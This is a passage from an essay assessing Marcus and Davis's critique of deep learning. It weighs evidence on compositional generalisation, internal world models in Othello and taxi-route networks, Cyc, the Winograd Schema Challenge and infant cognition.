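Lake and Baroni then made the test harder by training the networks on "jump" only by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. Someone who understands "jump" and "run twice" can immediately jump twice. The best network got 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. In another test, they trained networks on sequences of up to 22 actions and tested them on longer ones, and the best score was 20.8 per cent.

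They also looked at the vectors inside one of the networks. "Run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with "look", so the network had grouped those two verbs together. The command closest to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15 with it. The network had not learned that "jump" was the same sort of word, so nothing it had learned about "run twice" carried over to "jump".

Lake and Baroni thought the networks lacked rules with variables, such as translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x). The rule about Kennedy is of the same kind. But they left open the possibility that networks could learn such rules. When they added 32 different "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the other "jump" commands rose to 88.4 per cent. They also suggested training networks on many tasks with similar rules.

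Other researchers soon disputed or improved on the result. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that the test does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a different type of network did better, but its errors were so unsystematic that it had evidently not fully mastered any of the rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a substantial improvement from a network that handles grammar and meaning separately. This result partly supports Marcus and Davis, because the network's designers built the separation in.

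### Variables that nobody built in

Large language models provided a better test, because nobody had designed them to handle variables. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a kind of task that Marcus and three colleagues had used in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old babies learn rules. The model sees two sequences with the same pattern and has to finish a third. If the pattern is ABA, for instance, the model might see "lamp river lamp" and "stone cup stone", and should then complete "chair green" with "chair". The other pattern was ABB. The words are random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Llama3-70B, an openly available model, got 95 per cent right.

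Yang and colleagues then studied the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They found three groups of heads that work in turn:

1. Heads in the early layers detect that the third word of a sequence repeats the first or the second, and encode its role (A or B) largely independently of which word it is.
2. Heads in the middle layers use the roles in the finished sequences to predict which role comes next.
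3. Heads in the later layers find the word that has this role in the unfinished sequence, and the model outputs it.

In the lamp example, the second step gives "A" and the third turns A into "chair". The letter works like the x in the rule about Kennedy.

Yang and colleagues interfered with the heads because finding a pattern inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. They copied the heads' outputs from one text into another where the same word had the opposite role, and the model's output shifted towards the answer that the copied role implied. As they switched off more of the heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all the heads were off.

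The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the early and middle heads also kept some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues think this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

They conclude that Marcus was wrong to think networks need built-in machinery for symbols, but that their results support the old view that abstract reasoning needs symbols of some kind. This seems right, and it counts against the strong claim, because a network trained on examples had acquired something that works much like a variable.

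It remained unclear why Llama had learned this when Lake and Baroni's networks had not. To find out, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. In a text with the pattern ABA, they replaced the network's internal code for role A with its code for role B. They then measured the "flip rate", which is how often the network gave the answer that would be right for ABB. A high flip rate means the network has abstract roles and relies on them.

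The variety of the training data made an enormous difference:

| What Li and Webb changed | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different words | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules (with 100 words) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | 100%: near 0% | 0%: 98% |

When every word always had the same role in training, a network could do well by memorising which words were As and which were Bs. Networks trained this way on a small vocabulary failed when Li and Webb swapped the words' roles, but those trained on larger vocabularies passed.

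The design of the network mattered far less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the flip rate stayed at about 90 per cent or higher. A plain network with no attention heads reached 100 per cent in all five runs, although it needed about twice as much training.

This gives a plausible explanation of the "jump" failure, since Lake and Baroni's language had only a handful of verbs. It also supports Marcus and Davis's claim that networks take shortcuts when their data allow it. But in these experiments, more varied data fixed the problem without a new kind of machine. Li and Webb's networks were small, their tasks were artificial, and the networks shared only the first of Llama's three steps, so the finding may not fully apply to large models.

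### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, for signs that it uses background knowledge. Its 2025 paper *On the biology of a large language model* traces how the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer, Austin, depends on two facts that are not in the prompt: Dallas is in Texas, and Austin is the capital of Texas. This inference is very similar to the one about Kennedy, except that nobody had typed in the facts or the rule.

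A network could get this right by associating "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin". Anthropic's researchers instead found an intermediate step that stood for Texas, which they could manipulate. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the study, describes a similar test on the phrase "the opposite of small is". When the researchers replaced the internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", the model's answer changed from "large" to "little".

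So at least one network can store background facts and chain them together. But the chains were short, the researchers selected the prompts, and the results don't show how often the model reasons this way. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that it doesn't understand how its models do most of what they do.

### What would count as a cognitive model?

A cognitive model is much more complex than a fact about Texas. Marcus and Davis say that a reader's model of a story is not tied to any one use, and that the reader can use it to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In Communications of the ACM, they add that the model has to represent individuals, with something like a database record for each, as well as general categories.

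Right answers alone can't show that a network has an internal model of a situation. Researchers would need to find something inside the network that corresponds to the situation itself, not just to the words describing it, and that changes when the situation changes. They would also need to show that the network uses this model. If they altered the part that represents where the wallet is, the network's answers about the wallet should change to match. The model should also help the network answer questions unlike those in its training data.

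Nobody knows exactly what a network should represent after reading a novel, so researchers have mostly looked at games and maps, where the true situation is easy to write down.

### A board that the network never saw

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any enemy discs they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small version of GPT on 20 million random games. The network received only lists of moves such as "E3", with no rules and no picture of a board. Its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

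The network had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. When tested on games with that opening, this network still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

They looked for the board using a probe, a small separate program trained to predict the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal numbers. The best probe was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for the same sort of probe on an untrained network.

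Simpler probes, which just take weighted sums, never got their error rate below 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found a simple representation of the board by labelling each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of by colour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

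Li and colleagues also checked whether the network used its board. They changed its internal numbers so that the probe showed a different state for one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 it would have made if its predictions had stayed the same. The method worked even for positions that could never come up in a real game.

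This meets most of the requirements for a cognitive model. The network represents the situation, updates that representation with every move and relies on it. The experiment resembles the question about the bulge in Mr. Thompson's pocket, although the researchers made the change themselves instead of asking the network to imagine it. But Othello has only 64 squares and a few exact rules, and players don't have to guess at anyone's motives.

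### The taxi driver's map

The strongest evidence against internal models came from a study based on taxi rides, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on lists of turns from routes through Manhattan, which were either the shortest possible, roughly the shortest or random. The networks seemed excellent, as nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest path between new pairs of places 97 per cent of the time.

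Vafa and colleagues argued that legal turns are weak evidence that a network has an accurate map, since a driver with a bad map can make many legal turns. They proposed a test that compares two routes to the same corner with the same destination. A driver has the same options after either route, so a network with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after both. A perfect map would score 1. The network trained on random routes scored 0.50, and the others scored 0.10 and 0.05.

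When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-route network's directions, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The network trained on shortest routes also handled detours badly, completing only about two thirds of its trips when the researchers forced a wrong turn 1 per cent of the time.

They found the same weakness in language models that solved seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on the equivalent test of whether it treated two descriptions of the same situation alike.

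Vafa and colleagues' findings gave Marcus and Davis an excellent example of good performance without understanding, but the team had inferred the map mainly from the directions the networks gave. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-route network and found an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's internal numbers at least 90 per cent of the time. They also edited those numbers to change the taxi's location on the internal map. In 200 sampled cases, the network then chose the right turn for the new location 93 per cent of the time, and it never did so without the edit.

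The network sometimes lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes, and when the signal for the current corner is weak, the code for another corner can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other corner but not at the current one. This happened especially on long trips that were still far from their destination, which made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

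This refutes the claim that the network trained on random routes had no coherent map. It doesn't refute the claim for the networks trained on efficient routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the intersections. As in Li and Webb's experiments, variety in the training data seems to determine the result. Vafa and colleagues had noticed the same thing in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did badly. This is a concern for practical uses, because people mostly write and drive with a purpose, so their records are less varied than random ones.

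### Planets without gravity

A street map is at least close to what a navigation network has to predict. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, training a network on simulated orbits of planets around their suns. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further on a small set of examples of the force on a planet, to test whether its force predictions for other cases would follow Newton's law of gravity. The predictions instead implied a nonsensical law, which varied between groups of solar systems.

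This is a demanding standard, since Kepler also predicted orbits well without discovering gravity. But it is close to the one Marcus and Davis set. They wanted machines to understand causes in a way that would carry over to new questions, and this network's rules of thumb did not carry over.

Vafa and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in Othello. When they gave networks small new tasks that depended on the state of the board, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. So even when a probe can recover the board, the network may not use it for a new task.

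*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why gravity failed to emerge, even with 20 billion tokens of training data. The taxi network shows why we shouldn't conclude too soon that there is nothing to find inside a network. But an internal map is of little use to passengers if the network still often gives them wrong directions.

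## What is common sense, and do machines have it now?

A reader needs background knowledge to build a cognitive model of a story. Someone who had never heard of pockets could not work out why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket. Marcus and Davis conclude the chapter on reading in Rebooting AI by saying that computers can't read because "they lack even a basic understanding of how the world works".

They call this missing understanding common sense. In another article, *AI's hardest problem?*, they define it as the basic knowledge we expect ordinary people to have, such as that people don't like losing money and that a wallet can go in a pocket. Davis and Marcus (2015) opened an earlier review by asking whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot leaves the hole in the carrot or in the pin. People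 can answer these questions without being taught, and few have ever read the answers.

### Time, space and cause

In their *New York Times* article, Marcus and Davis argue that much of common sense requires the concepts of time, space and causality. People know, for instance, that an animal is alive from birth until death, that it is always somewhere, and that two animals can't ordinarily be in the same place at the same time.

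To determine whether George Washington owned a computer, a program has to reason about time, placing his life and the invention of the computer on the same timeline. Google and Talk to Books both failed to do this. Talk to Books returned twenty passages, including some about Washington and some about the invention of computers, with no meaningful connection between them.

Their example of space and causality is a cheese grater. A young child who has never seen one can figure out why the holes have sharp edges, where the cheese will drop through and which part to hold. Marcus and Davis wrote that no existing AI could properly work out what an object does from its shape, even if it could label a picture of a grater correctly.

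They also imagine a program trained to tell photographs of Siamese cats from photographs of the baseball player Derek Jeter. Two Siamese cats in one photograph are unremarkable. But there is only one Jeter, and he can't be in two places at once, so a photograph that shows him twice must have been doctored, unless he is standing next to a mirror or a poster of himself. People allow for such exceptions without effort, which is a large part of why common sense is hard to write down.

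Common sense also includes knowledge of particular kinds of objects and of people. Marcus and Davis told InfoQ that a robot waiter should know not to give a guest a broken wine glass. Nobody would think to put this in the waiter's instructions, so it would have to work it out from knowing that broken glass cuts, that a drink leaks through a crack, and that guests don't want either to happen.

Only one of these examples, the question about Washington, includes a test on a real program. The others are good illustrations of what Marcus and Davis mean by common sense, but they are not evidence that machines lacked it.

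### Why household robots are harder

Marcus and Davis write that the need for common sense is "arguably even more pressing for robotics" than for language. People can ignore a silly answer from a search engine, but a robot acts on its mistakes and may do damage before anyone notices.

One of the book's cartoons shows a robot sawing up the couch after being asked to put everything in the living room away. The robot has taken the request literally, but people understand that "everything" means the toys and the cups, and that a couch in a living room is already where it belongs. Marcus described the cartoon in Carroll's podcast interview *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense* and said that nobody had even a candidate solution to the problem.

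In a review of the book, the writer Nicholas Meverel quotes its list of five things that any intelligent creature has to compute:

1. where it is
2. what is happening in the world around it
3. what it should do right now
4. how it should implement its plan
5. what it should plan to do over the longer term to achieve its goals

Unlike a program that answers written questions, the robot waiter can't skip most of this list. If a guest drops a glass in front of it, it has to notice, stop before it rolls over the pieces, find another way across the room, and decide whether fetching a broom now matters more than serving drinks. It also has to keep the other glasses upright throughout.

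Meverel thinks engineers can't build even a robot maid. To pick up a mess, it would have to know what a mess is, and no measurement can settle that. A mess is a departure from a well-ordered room, and what counts as well ordered depends on everything people might use the room for. He concludes that the maid would need a general understanding of human life, and that nobody can program such an understanding because thought doesn't consist of explicit rules.

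He is right about messes, but his conclusion applies only to programs that need a definition. A network can learn from examples to tell tidy rooms from untidy ones without anyone defining either, much as children do. His argument is a better objection to AI researchers' first attempts to write common sense down.

### Scripts

In the 1970s Roger Schank, then at Yale, proposed giving computers "scripts" for familiar situations. A restaurant script lists the usual roles, such as customer and waiter, and the usual events in order: the customer comes in, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. If a story mentions only that John ordered a lobster and left a large tip, a program with this script can infer that he ate the lobster and probably liked it.

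Marcus and Davis call Schank's examples insightful, but they think understanding stories takes far more knowledge, of many more kinds, than scripts can hold. Finding Mr. Thompson's wallet, for example, has no usual order of events. Researchers found collecting all this knowledge daunting, and most eventually moved on to more approachable problems such as web search.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat loved telling people about a 1980s program that had diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023). In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand, and he ran it until his death in 2023. Davis (2016) writes in *Evaluating CYC* that the original plan was to encode the knowledge in 400 sample articles. Lenat expected Cyc to start learning for itself by reading once people had entered enough knowledge, according to the essayist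 Yuxi Liu, quoted in mjtsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

According to Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Cyc's staff took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's knowledge, as in "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that the head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then made each fact as general as they could while keeping it usually true, so "horses have heads" became "animals have heads". They added that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another animal.

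Sometimes one general rule could replace a great many specific ones. Telling Cyc that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take about a hundred million rules. Cyc's staff instead gave it the biologists' classification of species and the single rule that two groups share no members unless one is a branch of the other.

Cyc's reasoning is easiest to follow in an example from the same paper. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc can use six rules of thumb:

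- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows what happened and who did it.
- People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

In logical notation, the first rule is:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

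This means that for any x and y, if x is a person and x is y's parent, then x loves y. To prove that the person is smiling, the program first assumes that the person is not smiling. It then combines statements two at a time. The first two rules together imply that people love their daughters, so this person loves this daughter. After about half a dozen more steps, the program reaches a contradiction, rejects its assumption and answers that the person is smiling. It can also print the whole chain of reasoning.

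The answer is only likely, because parents don't always smile. Errors of this kind add up over a long argument, and Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, the whole argument would hold only 37 per cent of the time. Cyc can also produce arguments against a conclusion, which helps, but only if someone has entered the relevant exceptions.

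Speed was an even bigger problem, since Cyc had to find the right half-dozen rules among tens of millions. Its engineers wrote more than 1,100 reasoning programs, each for a particular kind of question. One stores chains of locations in advance, so that Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of working outwards from Texas. A general method of proof was supposed to be the last resort. In a footnote, Lenat disclosed that it had failed to finish in time on more than a million queries in a row, and that his team had quietly turned it off about ten years earlier. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. So Cyc reasoned with shortcuts that people had designed, and had nothing to fall back on when none applied.

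In *CYC* (1995), Lenat estimated that the Cyc project had so far taken 100 person-years and produced about a million handwritten rules. By 2023, it had taken 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of assertions. In *Cyc*, Liu puts the cost at 200 million dollars and concludes that Cyc failed, with no evidence that it ever had general intelligence.

Others have judged Cyc more kindly. Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, calls it "a magnificent experiment" that showed the need for something beyond logic. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, places it between success and failure, noting that the company was still in business after forty years. But Marcus was Lenat's friend and co-author, and survival is a low standard for a project that set out to give machines common sense. Outsiders also have trouble judging the results because Cyc is proprietary. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing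 its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this secrecy may be one reason other researchers never took it up.

Marcus and Davis therefore had good reason in 2019 to think hand-coding would not be enough. They wrote that language was too complex for people to encode everything it required.

Learning from text looked no better to Marcus and Davis, because deep learning picks up what is in its training data and writers leave common sense out. But unstated knowledge still affects how people write, and billions of sentences might contain enough traces of it for a network to learn from. In 2019, researchers already had a test that could help show whether those traces were enough.

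### Elsie and her aunt

Marcus and Davis give the example of a woman called Elsie, who "tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer". Grammatically, "she" could be either woman, but readers know it is the aunt, because callers don't answer their own calls. If the sentence ends instead with "but she didn't get an answer", then "she" is Elsie.

Such a pair is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used one in 1972. In his example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocate it. Hector Levesque proposed using these pairs as a test, and Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set out the rules in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

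A program is given one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to identify who or what the pronoun refers to. The pairing defeats simple tricks. A program that always picks the nearest noun, for example, is right about one sentence of a pair and wrong about the other, so it averages 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

The rules also exclude sentences that a program could solve by word association. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can pick the racecar just because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so Levesque and colleagues changed the racecar to a delivery truck. They wanted the test to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistics about a large body of text would reveal the answers.

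Davis wrote most of the schemas himself, at a rate of about three an hour. For a few years they looked like an excellent test. The only contest, held in 2016, began with a round of sixty pronoun questions, mostly from books. The best of six programs answered 58 per cent correctly, and nobody won a prize, according to the contest's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

Then the scores rose very quickly. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history of the test that Marcus also co-wrote, collected the results. Except for the 2016 contest, these are for the same 273 sentences:

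| Date | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry, on sixty other questions | 58% |
| 2018 | Rule-based program that looked up relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language model built for the task | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, another language model, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with extra training on similar questions | 90.1% |
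| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

People score between 90 and 96 per cent on most collections of Winograd schemas. *Rebooting AI*, published in September 2019, describes them as one of the most challenging tests available to machines. Two months later, a neural network was doing about as well on them as people.

RoBERTa's extra training came from WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 questions built partly because the original test was becoming too easy. Its designers filtered out questions that a simple program could answer from word associations. The best score on the filtered questions rose from 79.1 per cent to 91.3 per cent in about two years, compared with 94 per cent for people.

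### Did they move the goalposts?

Kocijan and colleagues accept that machines have beaten the test, but deny that the machines have common sense. They have several reasons.

Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 schema sentences were flawed because word associations gave away the answers. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. Another team argued that lenient scoring and leaks from the training data had also inflated the results, and found that accuracy fell significantly when they corrected for both.

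The test is also narrow. Levesque's best-known schema is about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large. A person who understands this also knows how to pack a box, and that a quart of milk won't fit in a smaller bottle. A program with extra training on pronouns may not be able to use what it learned for anything else. Models that picked the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation from a list. Hardly any of the schemas deal with what one person thinks another person believes, or with crafts such as knitting.

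These are reasonable points, but Davis had expected much more from the test ten years earlier. Levesque and colleagues, including Davis, wrote that their claim "in its strongest form" might be that anything that passed was "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred the weaker claim that it would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people. They called it "wildly implausible" that statistics could settle Winograd's sentence about the councillors. If statistical methods worked better, they said, "so be it", but they added that programs using statistics alone would not be in the spirit of the test.

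So Davis, at least, did change his standard after machines met it. (Marcus was not an author of the original proposal.) Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that it was a mistake to assume a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, and they describe the test's defeat as "sobering".

Their objection also predates the programs' success. In February 2011, when no program could do the task, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the test would inspire clever tricks for solving schemas without progress on understanding. Several other researchers gave similar warnings. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), by other authors, likewise argues that programs can exploit weaknesses in the test without human-level intelligence.

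Two results are hard to explain as tricks. In June 2019, a network got 89 per cent on schemas that Davis and his colleagues had never published, so it can't have memorised the answers. GPT-3 got 88.3 per cent without extra training on pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the study behind much of their criticism did not cover models like GPT-3.

Their concession also weakens the book's argument. Marcus and Davis used Elsie and her aunt to argue that there is often no way to resolve an ambiguity "without actually understanding what is going on". If that is true, a machine that resolves nine out of ten has some understanding. But Kocijan and colleagues now think it is false, in which case Elsie's phone call was never evidence that machines need common sense to read. Either way, Marcus and Davis were wrong that deep learning couldn't begin to tackle this kind of problem.

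### Common sense in multiple choice

Researchers have built many other tests of common sense, and Davis's collection of these benchmarks had reached 157 by 2022. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes three of the best known. CommonsenseQA has about 12,000 questions about everyday knowledge. In HellaSwag, the program picks the most plausible sentence to complete a paragraph. PIQA has 21,000 questions about practical actions and about what objects are made of and used for.

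All three are multiple choice, which is typical. Kocijan and colleagues examined 56 of the text benchmarks in Davis's collection and found none that let a program answer questions in its own words. A program may find the right option by elimination, or because wrong options tend to have a certain style. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) criticises many of these tests as ad hoc and cites evidence that models do well by using statistical quirks unrelated to meaning. *Watson & Holmes* adds that questions leak into training data and that many benchmarks lack consistent human scores for comparison.

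Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any collection of short questions can test common sense. They suggest having a program read a long document and answer open-ended questions about it, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. The tests on whole novels come close to the first suggestion, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of almost 80 per cent would have astonished most people in 2019. A program probably needs a good deal of everyday knowledge to do that well.

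### Knowing and using

Many of the early failures, such as the table in the doorway, seemed to come from gaps in a model's knowledge, and larger models avoided a lot of them.

Another kind of failure lasted longer. Lenat and Marcus report that in 2023 ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether he dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know. It evidently had the fact but didn't use it. Cyc had the opposite weakness. It applied its rules consistently, but its knowledge was limited to what people had typed in and what followed from it.

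*Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 Yale Review essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, argues that this inconsistency has persisted through several generations of models. Mitchell accepts that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. But they may answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with another wording that means the same to a person.

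One of her examples is a school arithmetic problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. How many does he have? The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this. This is a failure of common sense, since such details don't change the arithmetic.

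Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, who had earlier argued that predicting the next word well requires understanding the world. In late 2025 he said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The admission is significant because he has strong reasons to think well of the technology. The models may still have learned something about the world, however. The Apple result applies only to models available by 2025, which companies have since replaced.

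Marcus still thinks machines lack common sense. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, he traces the problem back to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and wrote about common sense in 1959. The subtitle makes a weaker claim than the title, that what is obvious to people "still isn't always obvious to machines". In 2019, he and Davis wrote as if such things were almost never obvious to machines.

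That "always" matters most for robots. A chatbot that explains why a guest shouldn't get a broken wine glass has the knowledge that Marcus and Davis wanted the robot waiter to have. The waiter also has to see the crack, even in poor light or with somebody's hand around the stem, and use that knowledge while moving through a crowd. Mitchell notes that benchmark scores rarely predict how well a system will do in the real world, so a high score on PIQA is a reason to let a robot try clearing the table, but only cautiously, perhaps with plastic cups first.

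## What kind of system did the authors want built?

Marcus and Davis did not expect more training examples to produce a dependable robot waiter. They wanted engineers to take hints from the human mind, which already has common sense. Their Communications of the ACM article, which condenses a chapter of Rebooting AI, offers eleven "clues" from psychology, linguistics and philosophy. They can be grouped by what a machine would need:

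| What a machine would need | Clues |
|---|---|
| Explicit, abstract representations | Rich internal representations; abstraction and generalisation; compositionality |
| Many different parts | No single principle behind intelligence; highly structured systems; several tools even for simple tasks; prior knowledge combined with information from the senses |
| Theories and causes | Concepts embedded in theories; causal relations |
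| Records of individuals | Tracking individuals |
| A head start | Innate knowledge |

The stored facts about Kennedy's trip to Berlin are explicit representations. People also have abstract concepts. They know what a sister is in general, as well as knowing some pairs of sisters, so someone who hears that Laura and Mary were both daughters of Charles and Caroline can work out that they were sisters.

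Marcus and Davis draw the idea of a system with many parts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described the mind as a society of specialised agents. In his account, drinking a cup of tea takes agents for grasping, balancing, thirst and moving. End-to-end learning, in which engineers train one network to turn raw input directly into output, is almost the opposite. Marcus and Davis say such systems, including an experimental Nvidia driving program, are hard to debug and rarely flexible enough.

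The other clues also come from everyday life. People take aspirin because they know it helps, even if they know no biochemistry. They remember that their own car has a dent in the trunk. Marcus and Davis think deep learning is better suited to facts about cars in general than to facts about one car.

Much of this describes how people think without showing that machines must think the same way. Marcus and Davis do, however, rely on research with children for some of the clues.

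### Why children say "goed"

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", as in "walked", but others are irregular, as in "sang" and "went". Children sometimes say "goed", which they can't have copied from adults.

Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker concluded from errors like "goed" that children use two mechanisms to form the past tense. One is a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb, and the other is a memory for irregular forms that works by association, much like a neural network. When a child's memory fails to supply "went", the rule produces "goed". Marcus and Davis see this as a hybrid system within one small part of grammar.

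The errors alone don't prove there are two mechanisms, because other researchers built single neural networks that learned both kinds of verb and made similar mistakes in the process. But the model shows how a rule and an associative memory could divide a task, which is the kind of design Marcus and Davis want more of.

### The raccoon that became a skunk

In a well-known experiment, the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that was surgically altered to look like a skunk. It ended up with a skunk's colouring and smell, as JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences* describes. Keil then asked the children which animal it was.

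Marcus and Davis report that the children were convinced it was still a raccoon. They take this as evidence that even children have a theory of biology, in which an animal's insides matter more than its looks. The same children accepted that a coffeepot could become a bird feeder.

That summary leaves out the children's ages. *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects* (Asplin, 1998) reports Keil's finding that kindergartners tended to think the animal had changed, while fourth-graders said it had not. Asplin repeated the experiment with fifteen seven-year-olds, fifteen ten-year-olds and fifteen adults. The youngest group usually said that the animal had changed and that its babies would look like its new form. Older participants often disagreed.

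Asplin, whose thesis committee included Marcus, also used animals that were new to the participants, such as the hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings. Every participant who expected an altered familiar animal to have babies like its original self expected the same of unfamiliar animals. Asplin concluded that they were applying a general rule, that a member of any species X has offspring of species X. This is good evidence for abstraction, since the participants had no experience of hoatzins.

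But the age difference matters for machine design, because if children develop this theory of biology only after years of learning, a good learner should arrive at it too and doesn't need to start with it. Marcus also used the example to criticize GPT-2, which wrote that a raccoon in a skunk costume "will be a skunk". Many five-year-olds made the same mistake about Keil's raccoon, although a costume should be less misleading than surgery.

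### What infants know about objects

The evidence for innate knowledge comes from much younger children. *Initial knowledge* (Spelke, 1994) describes an experiment in which infants saw an object move behind a screen. Another object, half hidden at the far side of the screen, then began to move in the same direction. The experimenter repeated this until the infants lost interest, then removed the screen and showed them two versions. In one, the first object hit the second, and in the other, it stopped short but the second object moved anyway.

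Infants who had watched the screened event looked longer at the version without contact than infants who had not seen it. The first group had apparently assumed that the objects touched behind the screen, so the gap was new to them. Other experiments found the same ability in infants as young as three months.

Spelke proposes that young infants reason about objects according to three principles:

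- Cohesion: an object moves as one connected, bounded thing.
- Continuity: it follows a connected path that nothing blocks.
- Contact: objects affect each other's motion only if they touch.

Infants lack other knowledge that seems more obvious. At six months, they looked longer when an object seemed to violate continuity, but not when it violated inertia. They also didn't seem to expect unsupported objects to fall.

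Spelke argues that this pattern is hard to explain by learning. Infants see things fall all the time, but they can't easily observe that objects exist continuously, because objects constantly disappear from view when infants move their eyes. Spelke also thinks infants could not learn how objects behave unless they could already pick objects out of what they see. To learn that unsupported things fall, an infant must be able to tell that the thing that lost its support is the thing that fell.

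This is a strong case, but Spelke admits that the experiments don't refute the view that infants learn these principles. Even a three-month-old has spent hundreds of hours looking at things. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke later proposed at least six systems of core knowledge, covering places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry.

### From children to machines

To discuss how much a machine should start with, Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes:

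cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

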